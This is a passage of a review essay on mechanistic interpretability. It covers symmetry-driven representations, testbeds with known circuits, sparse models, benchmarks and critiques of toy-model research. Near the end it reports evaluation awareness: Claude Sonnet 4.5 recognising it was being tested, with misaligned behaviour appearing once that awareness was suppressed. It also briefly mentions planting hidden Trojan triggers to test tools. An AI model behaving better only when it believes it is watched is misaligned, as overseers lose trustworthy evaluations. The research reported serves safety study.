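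These projections are mixtures of the entries of the representation's matrices, and they depend only on where a card goes, so researchers will find either representations or cosets in them, depending on which they look for. Both sets of researchers had missed how the neurons fit together. A complete circuit has a neuron for every pair of corners, and all its neurons project onto the same line. A candidate's score then depends only on how the candidate differs from the right answer, which makes the network equally reliable on every input.

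The three-card version also shows how the logits could mislead. It has nine neurons. When one fires, it subtracts its value from the answers it rules out and adds half of it to the others. Each wrong answer is what would result from slipping an extra rearrangement between the two shuffles:

| Extra rearrangement | Score from the matrix algorithm | Score from the nine neurons |
|---|---|---|
| None (right answer) | 2 | 4 |
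| Swap places 1 and 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Swap places 2 and 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Swap places 1 and 3 | 0 | −2 |
| Move all three, either way | −1 | −2 |

Across the six candidates, the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.89, although the nine neurons never multiply two matrices. The matrix algorithm's score is the number of cards in the right place, minus 1. Any method that gives higher scores to answers with more cards in the right place will produce scores that correlate with the algorithm's.

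The ablations had a similar weakness. Under all three accounts, the network uses the same directions in its activations, so deleting them ruins its performance whichever account is right. Stander and colleagues' interventions were more specific, but Wu and colleagues repeated them on a network that the coset account could not fit and got similar results.

Wu and colleagues therefore used compact proofs, which test an explanation by whether it helps guarantee a network's accuracy. Using the coset account, they could guarantee only 0% accuracy for all 100 of their networks. Using their own account, they could guarantee at least 95% for 45 of them, in about a third of the time it takes to run every input, but only 0% for roughly half. In many of the networks where their account failed, they found that the neurons projected onto different lines or some pairs of corners were missing. So even the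 best account of this task covers only about half of the networks. However, a 0% guarantee is weak evidence against an explanation, because turning an informal account into a proof involves choices that may be too pessimistic.

Their account also explains why networks learned the standard representation much more often than another with the same number of dimensions. Chughtai and colleagues had expected networks to prefer representations with fewer dimensions, but that would not explain the difference. The standard representation needs five points, and so at least 25 neurons, while the other needs ten points and 100 neurons. Across all the representations of this group, the number of points, not the number of dimensions, predicts how often networks learn each one.

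I think symmetry correctly predicted the representations the network uses here, but not the algorithm it applies to them. The same is true of modular addition, where the Clock and Pizza algorithms both start by placing numbers on circles but compute the sum differently.

### Wider facts about a group

In *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?*, Kvinge, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) tested whether transformers and MLPs trained only to combine elements of a group also learn general facts about that group. They used three kinds of group.

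In modular addition, a + b equals b + a. During training, networks gave the same answer to a + b and b + a more often than to other pairs of problems with equal sums. When Kvinge and colleagues left a number out of training completely, the networks gave matching answers to a + b and b + a much less often for pairs with that number, though still more often than chance.

Addition also has the property that adding zero changes nothing. The experiments showed no sign that networks learned this. Accuracy on sums with zero rose in step with overall accuracy, and networks could not add zero to a number they had never seen. I think the test with unseen numbers is too strict, because nothing in training connects the input for an unseen number to the output for the same number.

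The evidence was better for subgroups. Simple classifiers could often detect from a network's activations whether both inputs belonged to a particular subgroup, and were less accurate for random sets of the same size. But the results varied between runs, and in some accurate networks the classifiers did little better than chance. In transformers trained on permutations of five objects, the subgroup of even permutations was detectable in runs that took over 100 epochs to learn the task, but not in those that took 20 to 50.

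Kvinge and colleagues suggest that networks are more likely to learn a fact if it simplifies many cases. With 100 numbers, the order of the inputs doesn't matter for any of the 10,000 pairs, but only 199 pairs include zero.

### Circles in language models

Symmetry also seems to affect networks trained on tasks other than mathematics. A curve in a photograph can appear at almost any angle. Olah and colleagues found in 2020 that image models learn rotated copies of the same feature. This symmetry is only approximate, since photographs rarely show people or houses upside down.

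In language models, the best-known examples are days and months. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, grouped similar features from sparse autoencoders and found circles of days and months, in calendar order, in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They then asked questions such as which day is two days from Monday:

| Model | Days (of 49) | Months (of 144) |
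|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

In the two larger models, Engels and colleagues moved the starting day or month to a different point on its circle and replaced the rest of the activation with an average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation did, so the models use the information on the circle.

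Language models can represent months on a circle without rotating it to calculate. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B turns months into ordinary numbers before adding. GPT-2 has the circles too, but it scores at about chance. As with permutations, a researcher can correctly predict the representation from the task's symmetry and still be wrong about the computation.

The circle may also be less continuous than it looks. Engels and colleagues noticed that "very early on Monday" moves the point for Monday slightly towards Sunday. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) measured such shifts in Llama 3.1 8B at about 6 degrees at most, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted time by less than 0.02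 hours, whereas an equally large move in another direction changed it by one to two hours.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie on a circle. This doesn't contradict the symmetry argument, which covers only shifts by whole days and so implies nothing about the points between those states.

### Where the circles come from

If GPT-2 can't do calendar arithmetic, it must have learned its circles for some other reason. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace them to how often words appear near each other. For words i and j, they define

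$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac12(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)}$$

where $P_{ij}$ is the probability of finding the two words close together, and $P_iP_j$ is what that probability would be if they were unrelated. For months, M depends mostly on the interval between them. January and February, for instance, have about the same value as November and December.

If M depended only on the interval, it could be written as $C(i-j)$, and multiplying it by a wave would only rescale the wave:

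$$\sum_j C(i-j)\cos(wj) = \lambda\cos(wi)$$

Here $\lambda$ is a number that depends on the frequency. Earlier research had shown that word-embedding models, which give each word a single fixed vector, learn the patterns with the largest $\lambda$. In the text Karkada and colleagues studied, these patterns are the slowest waves. The slowest cosine and sine place the twelve months on a circle, and faster waves add smaller ripples.

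Years don't wrap around, so the same reasoning predicts an open, rippled curve. Karkada and colleagues found such curves for years in word embeddings and in a language model. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers had reported a similar curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku for character counts, which the model uses to determine when to start a new line.

When Karkada and colleagues deleted the counts of how often months appear together from Wikipedia's statistics, the months still formed a circle in the right order. (They left out "May" because it has another meaning.) The use of words such as "ski" and "beach" also varies with the season, so these words carry enough information to recover the order of the months.

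### What an approximate symmetry can predict

Real text never has an exact symmetry. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, extended the theory to other groups and measured how close the data come. They averaged all the values that an exact symmetry would make equal, and calculated how much of the variation those averages explained. They then compared the positions that the theory predicts with the real ones, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match:

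| Words or objects | Source | Variation explained by the symmetry | Match with predicted positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | Wikipedia text | 87% | 0.96 |
| 24 major and minor chords | Bach's chorales | 82% | 0.98 |
| 188 stars and constellations | Activations of Mistral Large 2 | 49% | 0.92 |

For chords, the symmetries are moving every note up or down by the same amount and turning major chords into minor ones. The theory predicts two interlocking circles, which form the circle of fifths that musicians use. For stars, the symmetries are rotations of the sky, and the theory predicts a sphere and some finer patterns.

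An approximate symmetry can predict the main shape well even when it explains only half of the variation, but it predicts detail less reliably. For chords, the match falls from 0.98 in the strongest plane to 0.94 and 0.80 in the next two. For stars, it falls from 0.92 for the sphere to 0.73 for the next set of patterns.

The star result is the least secure, because the theory is about word embeddings and Storan and colleagues applied it to a language model's activations. They looked for the same symmetry in text and found no sign of it in 17 million words of Wikipedia. They found a weaker sphere in four astronomy books, with a match of 0.55 compared with 0.22 by chance, but they had picked those four out of 24 because the books' word counts already followed positions in the sky. Their simulations suggest that 32 to 64 times as much text of this kind would produce a sphere as clear as the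 model's.

Storan and colleagues acknowledge that many families of words will have no such symmetry. For most tasks people give language models, such as summarizing a report or finding a flaw in an argument, nobody knows of a transformation that would change the answer in an exactly predictable way.

Even for months, word counts don't fully explain the circle. Karkada and colleagues found that when a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the circle becomes more regular from layer to layer. The model must be using the context to do this, and a theory of fixed word vectors can't describe how.

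## What can be learned from models between toys and frontier systems?

Most language tasks have no exact symmetry, so researchers can't predict much about what a model will learn from the task alone. They have therefore also built networks that are harder than modular addition but still come with part of the answer (the ground truth). The more realistic the network, the less they know in advance:

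| Testbed | Size | Known in advance | What it adds to a toy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks trained to contain a chosen circuit | A few layers | The task and the circuit | Realistic-looking weights |
| Board-game models | 8 layers | The rules, and the board after every move | A mechanism that nobody designed |
| Story models with few active neurons | 5 layers | Which neurons contribute to each prediction | Natural language |
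| Code models with mostly zero weights | Up to tens of millions of non-zero weights | Which connections exist | Many skills in one network |
| Ordinary language models | 0.1 to 8 billion parameters | Only the right answers | Nothing artificial |

### Networks built around a known circuit

In ARC's *AlgZoo*, researchers know each network's task but not its mechanism. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) contains 86 transformers trained to implement mechanisms chosen in advance. Most of these mechanisms come from programs compiled with Tracr. The networks Tracr itself produces are a poor stand-in for trained ones because most of their weights are zero and none of their features are in superposition.

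The training makes a network respond to interventions as the program would. Suppose a program counts the x's in a sequence and then checks whether there are more than three. The researchers assign the count to one attention head. They run the program and the network on a sequence with five x's, replace the count in both with the count from a sequence with two x's, and train the network to change its answer from yes to no, as the program does.

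This still allows unassigned parts of the network to contribute to the computation. To prevent this, Gupta and colleagues also swapped activations in those parts and penalized any change in the output. The resulting networks pass both tests perfectly on held-out inputs. Replacing the unassigned activations with their averages has no effect either, but setting them to zero sometimes does, so even in these networks the "known" circuit depends on the type of ablation.

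Researchers who know a network's circuit can use it to grade methods that search for circuits. The grade is the probability that a method ranks a connection inside the circuit above one outside it. On 16 of the networks, a method called ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, clearly beat Subnetwork Probing, which learns a mask over the network. An earlier comparison of the two, on circuits that people had found by hand, was inconclusive. Edge attribution patching, which estimates each connection's effect from gradients, did poorly in its basic form, but a version that averages several gradients did not differ significantly from ACDC.

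However, these networks had unusually small gradients, possibly because Gupta and colleagues trained them until they were perfect. Small gradients would handicap methods that rely on them, so the way the testbed was made may explain part of the ranking.

### Board games

Board-game models learn their own mechanisms. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT to predict legal moves in Othello. In this game, placing a disc flips any line of opposing discs between it and another of the player's discs. The network sees only the list of moves, so it has to work out who holds each square, but a researcher can calculate the board exactly.

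Li and colleagues used probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property from a network's activations. A non-linear probe could recover the board, but a linear one, which can only use fixed directions, did badly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the labels were the problem:

| Probe | Labels for each square | Best accuracy |
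|---|---|---|
| None (guess the most common state) | Black, white, empty | 61.8% |
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Non-linear | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

The network represents each disc relative to the player about to move. A black disc is "mine" on one move and "yours" on the next, so no fixed direction can represent black. The relative version is presumably simpler to use because the rules are the same for both players.

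Nanda and colleagues then edited the network's internal representation of the board by adding a "mine" or "yours" direction for one square. They compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. The predictions averaged 0.10 errors with the edit and 2.72 without it. The idea of features as directions held in this larger network, but researchers who knew the board perfectly missed the directions at first because they had described the board in the wrong terms.

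The board is also only part of the mechanism. Late in the game, the network often gets all the legal moves right in an earlier layer than it gets the whole board right. Nanda and colleagues suspect that it also has simpler circuits for endgames, when most empty squares are more likely to be legal moves. Editing the board still changes the predicted moves in endgames, so the network may use several circuits at once.

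Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, found that seven language models, including Mistral and LLaMA-2, also learned the board layout when trained on Othello games, so the result doesn't depend on one architecture. But the models learned from game transcripts, and the result doesn't show what they represent when they read ordinary text.

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, used Othello-GPT and a similar chess model to grade sparse autoencoders. They listed properties that a good dictionary of features should contain, such as "there is a knight on f3", and calculated two scores. Coverage measures how well, on average, the best feature for each property detects it. Reconstruction measures how well the board can be rebuilt from features that are right at least 95% of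 the time about some piece.

| Score | Autoencoder on an untrained network | Best autoencoder on the trained network | Linear probe on the trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, chess | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Coverage, Othello | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Reconstruction, chess | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Reconstruction, Othello | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The best dictionaries capture most of the board, but they seldom have a single feature for each piece on each square. They also lose some of the network's information about the board, since a linear probe can read nearly the whole board from the network. Researchers couldn't measure that loss in a language model, because they have no list of what the model ought to represent. The test's weakness is that a dictionary gets no credit for a real feature that Karvonen and colleagues didn't think to list.

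### Children's stories

TinyStories is a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4, and a very small network can learn to predict them well. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on it. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active can contribute at any position.

This makes the neurons much easier to label. GPT-4o-mini wrote a description of each neuron and then used it to judge which new passages would activate the neuron. It was right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons in an ordinary model with the same loss and 50% for guessing. When the prompt is "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons are enough to give "eat" 95% of its original probability. Fourteen of 15 other prompts needed no more than 50 neurons to reach the same standard.

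Each MLP's output is a sum of at most eight known vectors, which a dictionary method should find. Korznikov and colleagues compared a sparse autoencoder, which works from that output, with a transcoder, which works from the MLP's input. The transcoder's vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.71 with the true ones, compared with 0.47 for the autoencoder's.

The test favours the transcoder, though, because the transcoder has the same form as the layer it imitates, including the number of units and the limit of eight. An ordinary MLP has no such limit, so the transcoder's lead might be smaller there. Korznikov and colleagues also trained an ordinary MLP to imitate the sparse one, and each of its neurons mixed about 150 of the sparse MLP's neurons. This gives researchers a case of superposition in natural language where they know the separate parts.

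### Models with mostly zero weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) restricted the connections instead. They trained their models on Python code and, after every update, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. The sparsest models keep about one weight in 1,000. A neuron with only a few connections can't easily spread a feature across the network.

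"Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits" studies models in which most weights are zero. It uses 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, it looks for the smallest circuit that still does well when everything else in the model is frozen at its average value. The circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same pretraining loss.

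The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string. The main parts have only 41 connections to the whole network, so Gao and colleagues think a researcher could understand this circuit without knowing the task.

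The results are less encouraging on harder tasks. To close nested lists, the model averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough for a double bracket. The parts involved have 283 connections to the rest of the network. Still, the explanation led to a useful prediction. A long list dilutes the average, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. The model did make this mistake, as did ordinary models of similar ability.

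Gao and colleagues estimate that a weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary model of the same ability. For a given total size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller and the predictions worse. A larger model improves this trade-off, but the team has not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They don't expect the method to reach frontier models.

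The researchers therefore tried to link sparse models to ordinary ones by training a sparse model alongside an existing four-layer model, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two before each attention layer and MLP. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change to the ordinary model, that model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A similar test of whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. Each test transferred only one feature, which is far from enough to show that the ordinary model has the same circuit.

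### Are the small circuits real?

In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the experiment on another story dataset, SimpleStories. On two pronoun tasks, sparse models again had smaller circuits than an ordinary model. On the third task, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was less than on the pronoun tasks. The third task was the only one that used sentences from the training text.

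Drori then set a nonsense task, in which the model should write "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The model had no reason to have learned this rule, but the search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was over 95% accurate. The circuit for the real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes.

In another test, the model had to pick "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. Drori searched for circuits using only prompts where the two people had different genders. On those prompts, a circuit can succeed by choosing the pronoun that doesn't match the second name. Many of the circuits failed almost completely when both people had the same gender, though the full model was right 81% of the time.

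A search for the smallest circuit can assemble a shortcut that the model doesn't use. Drori blames the search, not the sparse training. Drori also set the parts outside the circuit to zero, while Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. Using zeros gives smaller circuits but may make them less faithful. The adversarial ablations used in parameter decomposition are one way to guard against such shortcuts.

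*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) tested single weights rather than circuits. A language model wrote a rule for when a weight matters. The researchers then removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applied, and checked on new text whether this restored the model's predictions. The rule held up for 15% of the non-zero weights sampled from the code model of Gao and colleagues and 9.6% of those from a sparse SimpleStories model, compared with 1.5% for an ordinary SimpleStories model and 0.4% for the 70-million-parameter Pythia model. This supports the claim that sparse training helps. But even in the sparse models, most non-zero weights had no short description that passed the test, which covers only when a weight matters and not what it does.

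Another method needs no special training. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate each weight matrix of an existing model as the product of two sparse matrices, so that each unit between the two reads from and writes to a few places. They replaced single matrices in models as large as Qwen3.5-27B and found circuits with fewer connections than transcoders gave, using less than 1% of the data. They replaced all the attention and MLP matrices only in GPT-2 small, after further training. A circuit with fewer connections isn't necessarily understandable to a person, and Drori's results are a reason to test these circuits on new kinds of prompt.

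### Do rankings carry over?

Researchers can develop methods more easily if the ones that do best on an easy testbed also do best on language models. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) provides the best data on this. The benchmark uses four ordinary language models and two heavily studied tasks, name completion and arithmetic. It adds two little-studied multiple-choice tasks, about the colours of objects and school science, to catch methods that work only on familiar cases. Mueller and colleagues also trained one network with a known circuit for the name task, in the style of *InterpBench*.

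On the ordinary models, nobody knows the true circuit. Mueller and colleagues instead keep various fractions of the connections and measure how far the resulting circuits depart from the full model's behaviour, with 0 as the best score. Seven methods ran on everything. The last two columns average their published scores over models and tasks:

| Method | Known circuit (higher is better) | Well-studied tasks (lower is better) | Unstudied tasks (lower is better) |
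|---|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution, gradients averaged over activations | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| Edge attribution, mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| Edge attribution, basic | 0.73 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Edge attribution, gradients averaged over inputs | 0.71 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Node attribution, averaged gradients | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| Node attribution, basic | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
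| Random choice | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The methods' rankings in the known-circuit column have a rank correlation of about 0.67 with their rankings on the well-studied tasks and 0.52 with those on the unstudied tasks. The correlation between the two sets of real tasks is 0.86. These figures are rough because there are only seven methods, and several are closely related. The columns also measure different things, since a circuit can reproduce a model's behaviour without being the one the model uses.

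Large differences between methods on the known circuit mostly carried over to the real models, but small ones didn't. Methods that score connections beat methods that score whole components in all three columns, except for information flow routes, which looks for similar vectors and makes no interventions. It tied for fourth place on the known circuit and came last on the real models. The winner on the known circuit also won on the well-studied tasks, but on the harder science questions in Llama 3.1 8B it did worse than the basic version of the same method, scoring 0.37 compared with 0.18 (lower is better).

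One result counts against Gupta and colleagues' suggestion that their testbed can rule methods out because a method that fails on small networks will not be faithful on large ones. Patching every connection exactly scored 0.28 on the known circuit, worse than random choice, but 0.02 on the name task in GPT-2 small, the best score of any method. Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples because it is slow, which may explain part of the reversal.

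For sparse autoencoders, the evidence is a little more encouraging. Karvonen and colleagues used their board games to develop p-annealing, a training method that gradually changes the penalty on active features, and it beat the standard method on those games. *CE-Bench* (2025) compared six designs on the language model Gemma-2-2B, and p-annealing was one of the two best. However, that benchmark predicts how interpretable features are and can't check them against known ones.

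The board-game results also correctly suggested that autoencoders in general find less than methods trained with the right labels. In *MIB*, a method trained on a variable such as "which option is correct" was the best at locating it, and autoencoder features did no better than the plain coordinates of the activations. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, similarly find that circuits built from ordinary MLP neurons are as sparse as those built from autoencoder features.

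Researchers can also test a specific finding from small models in larger ones, as Gao and colleagues did with long lists. In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) trained transformers with about 10 million parameters to add four numbers. The networks learned the leading digit first and the units digit last, the opposite of the order taught in school, even when they had to write the units digit first. Zhao and colleagues report similar behaviour in larger and pretrained models. They measured only the models' outputs, so their results don't show whether the circuits inside the models are also similar.

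## Is toy-model research searching only where it is easy to look?

Every testbed so far exists because someone could supply part of the answer in advance, so researchers may be studying what they can solve instead of what matters. This habit is called the streetlight effect, after a joke about a man who looks for his lost keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. Wang and colleagues compared their own study of how GPT-2 small picks names to this search. They had chosen the task largely because it was clearly defined and algorithmic, and they suspected that most other behaviours would be harder to explain.

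### Casper's argument

Casper set out the critique most fully in 2023, in a series of twelve posts called the Engineer's Interpretability Sequence. It has four steps:

1. Researchers choose tasks that they expect to be able to explain.
2. Those tasks have simple solutions, which a person can guess.
3. Guessing by hand will not work for large networks.
4. Success on such tasks is therefore weak evidence about the systems whose failures would matter.

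Casper objected that exploratory work on toy models made up most of the field, not that it was bad. In the series, Casper accepted such work and praised Nanda and colleagues' analysis of modular addition as thorough enough to leave little room for doubt.

### Choosing tasks that work

Casper noted that researchers rarely explained in their papers how they had picked a task, so readers could not tell how many other tasks the method had failed on. Suppose a method works on one task in ten. A team that tries 30 tasks and publishes only its three successes has written nothing false, but its readers will think the method is much better than it is.

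This kind of selection doesn't make any single finding wrong. The modular addition circuit would be just as real if Nanda and colleagues had chosen the task at random. But nobody can use a list of such successes to estimate how often the methods work.

Researchers can take steps to avoid studying only easy cases. ARC published a 432-parameter network that it had failed to explain, and Mueller and colleagues included tasks in *MIB* that hardly anyone had studied. The bigram-backcopy task was based on attention sinks, which its designers had already seen in language models, so ease was not the only reason for choosing it.

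### Solutions that are easy to guess

In *EIS V: Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research*, Casper argues that nobody should use deep learning on a problem if a person can easily write a program for it. If he is right, the tasks researchers can explain are the ones that don't need neural networks.

This argument depends on conflating the task function with the learned mechanism. A one-line program can do addition modulo 113, but it contains none of the cosines that the trained network uses. The learned mechanisms were not easy to guess. Nanda needed a week and a half to work out what the network was doing, and three teams gave three different accounts of networks that combine permutations.

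But knowing the task still narrows the search, and most of what a language model does has no existing mathematical theory. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, AI Frontiers, 2025) cites a remark by the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton that if simple rules could recognize pedestrians in images, people would have solved the problem long ago.

However, people can often follow a procedure that they could not have invented. Casper discussed this on AXRP (Filan, 2023) in connection with a 2019 experiment on image classifiers. Researchers altered images very slightly so that a classifier misidentified each one, then labelled the images with the classifier's wrong answers. Nearly all the labels looked wrong to people. Yet a new network trained on these images learned to classify ordinary images to a meaningful degree, so the alterations must have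 contained real patterns that people don't notice.

Filan suggested that such patterns might be like a mathematical regularity that seems random until someone proves a theorem about it. Casper agreed that this was possible, but thought researchers would need different basic concepts to describe the patterns. Othello-GPT is a modest example of that need, since linear probes worked well on it only once researchers labelled discs as "mine" or "yours".

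### Guessing by hand

Casper divides mechanistic interpretability into proposing a hypothesis and testing it, and considers proposing it the harder part. Proposing a hypothesis resembles program synthesis, in which a computer writes a program from a description or from examples of what the program should do. In 2023, program synthesis and automatic translation between programming languages both still failed on large problems.

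AI has since become much better at both. But Casper also pointed out that programming languages are made of discrete, readable symbols, while a network's weights are not. A system that translates Python into Java well may be unable to translate a network into Python.

Casper concluded that interpretability had to automate the search for hypotheses to be of much practical use. Researchers have begun to do so. Huang and colleagues' decompiler recovered short programs from small transformers without human guesses, and AI agents can identify most of the tasks in such networks. The claim that people do all the guessing was therefore more accurate in 2023 than it is now. The claim about scale has held up better, since the agents were much worse at describing mechanisms than at naming tasks, and in *Pando* even the best interpretability tool helped only a little.

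Testing a hypothesis can also be hard. Casper cites a 2020 study by Ramanujan and colleagues, who started with random weights and produced a working network only by deleting the weights that hurt performance. Part of a network may therefore perform a task when isolated but play no such role in the whole. Drori later showed the same danger in language models by finding a circuit for a nonsense rule about "is" and "when".

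### From toys to useful tools

One reader of *EIS V* objected that solving toy problems has often led scientists to theories that help with real ones. Casper agreed in general but doubted that this applied here, because toy problems might be fundamentally easier than real ones. Casper argued that nobody would expect to advance program synthesis by having people write and study short programs for modular addition. Casper also thought that toy research should eventually produce tools that can compete with other engineering methods, and saw no clear trend towards this after six years of research on circuits.

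Potts (2025) gives a partial counterexample in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. The discovery of induction heads in very small models led to better state space models, a type of language model that competes with transformers. However, those small models were not trained on a single exact task.

### Peas, mice and networks

Biologists also study simple systems to learn about complicated ones. Gregor Mendel worked out rules of inheritance using peas, which he could cross and whose traits he could count. Medical researchers use mice for experiments they can't do on patients. Drugs that cut off a tumour's blood supply worked in mice first and now treat many people, but plenty of other treatments that worked in mice have failed in people.

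In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues discuss the modular addition transformer as a possible "model organism". They warn that researchers may learn true things about it that have no practical benefit.

Biologists have reason to expect results from mice to apply to people because, as the post *On Model Organisms* explains, the two species share an ancestor and develop along similar pathways. Philosophers disagree about how essential this is. On one view, biologists extrapolate from one organism to another, often because of shared ancestry, whereas scientists who use theoretical models rely on known similarities between the model and its target. Sartori (2023), in *Model Organisms as Scientific Representations*, argues that organisms work in the same way as other scientific models. On this account, an inference from a mouse is justified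 if the mouse exemplifies certain properties and an appropriate mapping translates them into properties of people.

Toy networks and language models don't share an ancestor, so defenders of toy-model research can't argue from ancestry and have to explain what else the two have in common. Both usually have attention heads, MLPs and a residual stream, and both learn by gradient descent. They differ in their data, in how many tasks they perform, and in how crowded their features are. If a finding depends only on the shared parts, it is reasonable to expect it to carry over. Trott similarly proposes using a mechanism's function to judge whether it is likely to appear in other models.

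The evidence roughly fits this expectation. Attention sinks formed in both the bigram-backcopy network and language models, which both require attention weights to add up to 1. The uncrowded features and clean ablations found in the modular-addition network did not carry over to language models, because they depended on a single task and a simplified design.

The circles for numbers are a less clear-cut case, because they seem to have different causes in the modular addition network and in language models, much as wings evolved separately in birds and bats. A researcher who relied on the similarity would correctly predict the circles but misidentify their cause.

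### Closing the gap in steps

Liu, in *When I say "toy models", what do I mean?* (2026), considers this a common criticism of toy models: a result may hold in a real model for entirely different reasons. Liu, an AI researcher trained in physics, recommends connecting the two by small steps. Physicists can simplify only their model of the world, but AI researchers can simplify the network and the data independently:

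| | Simple network | Complex network |
|---|---|---|
| Simple data | Mathematical proofs and basic training behaviour | Controlled tasks for realistic language models |
| Complex data | Tests of whether the data has some structure, such as a symmetry | Mainstream AI |

Liu calls everything except mainstream AI a toy model. Researchers can move between a toy and a real model by changing one feature at a time. If the two behave differently, the behaviour must change at some step, and finding that step shows what the toy was missing.

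In an example from Liu, a diffusion model (a kind of network that generates images) showed an interesting behaviour on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of pictures in ten categories. A student reproduced the behaviour with a very small network and two-dimensional data, but couldn't tell whether the mechanism was the same. Liu suggested keeping the large network and reducing the data to ten images, one from each category.

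In Fu and colleagues' experiments on addition, whether transformers reliably learned the periods found in language models depended largely on whether each number fitted into one token.

### True, or worth the effort?

Whether toy results hold for larger models doesn't settle whether toy research is the best use of researchers' time. A finding might apply to every language model and still be useless. Researchers might also use a toy network to find a flaw in a popular method, even if the network's algorithm never appears anywhere else.

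The two questions also need different evidence. Researchers can check whether a toy result holds in a larger model by making a prediction from the toy and testing it in the larger model with an intervention. Judging whether the research was worth doing requires comparing it with what the same people could have achieved in other ways, and considering how soon anyone needs the results.

Casper's argument combines both questions, but the recommendations are mostly about effort. In the interview with Filan, Casper gave three reasons for more engineering: very powerful AI might arrive soon, most interpretability research aimed at safety was basic science at the time, and practical tests make it easier to see whether the field is making progress. In one test, researchers plant a Trojan, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, and see whether an interpretability tool can find it.

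### The pragmatic programme

Nanda has moved in a similar direction since the modular addition study. He had already warned against building elegant theories from toy models without checking that the theories describe real language models. In December 2025, he announced that his team at Google DeepMind had shifted from ambitious reverse engineering to what it calls pragmatic interpretability.

The team now starts with a problem that matters for the safety of future AI and looks for a proxy task, a measurable version of the problem that it can study in current models. It still allows exploration driven by curiosity, but tries to check after about two weeks whether the work has produced anything that helps with a proxy task. It does not consider toy networks, or even GPT-2 small, reliably useful settings, and it expects a stronger justification for projects that use them.

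In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda supports the change with an example from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in a set of safety tests, but it had often recognized that it was being tested. Without having to reverse-engineer a circuit, Anthropic's researchers found the difference between its activations on prompts such as "you're in a test" and on prompts about talking to a real user. When they subtracted that difference while the model ran, misaligned behaviour appeared in roughly 8% of cases.

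The example shows that a simple method can solve an important problem. It is less useful for comparing research programmes, because Nanda chose it because it succeeded, just as interpretability researchers choose tasks they can explain. His team also acknowledges that the subtracted direction could contain concepts related to misalignment, which might have caused some of the bad behaviour, although it doubts this happened.

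The team's experience with sparse autoencoders is broader evidence. It spent most of 2024 on them, at first trying to improve how accurately they reconstructed a model's activations. Nanda says he learned little from this. When the team tried practical tasks, autoencoders were good at suggesting unexpected explanations, but simpler methods were better at detecting or changing a concept researchers already had in mind. The team did compare methods here, but it tested autoencoders, not small algorithmic networks.

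### A broader rejection

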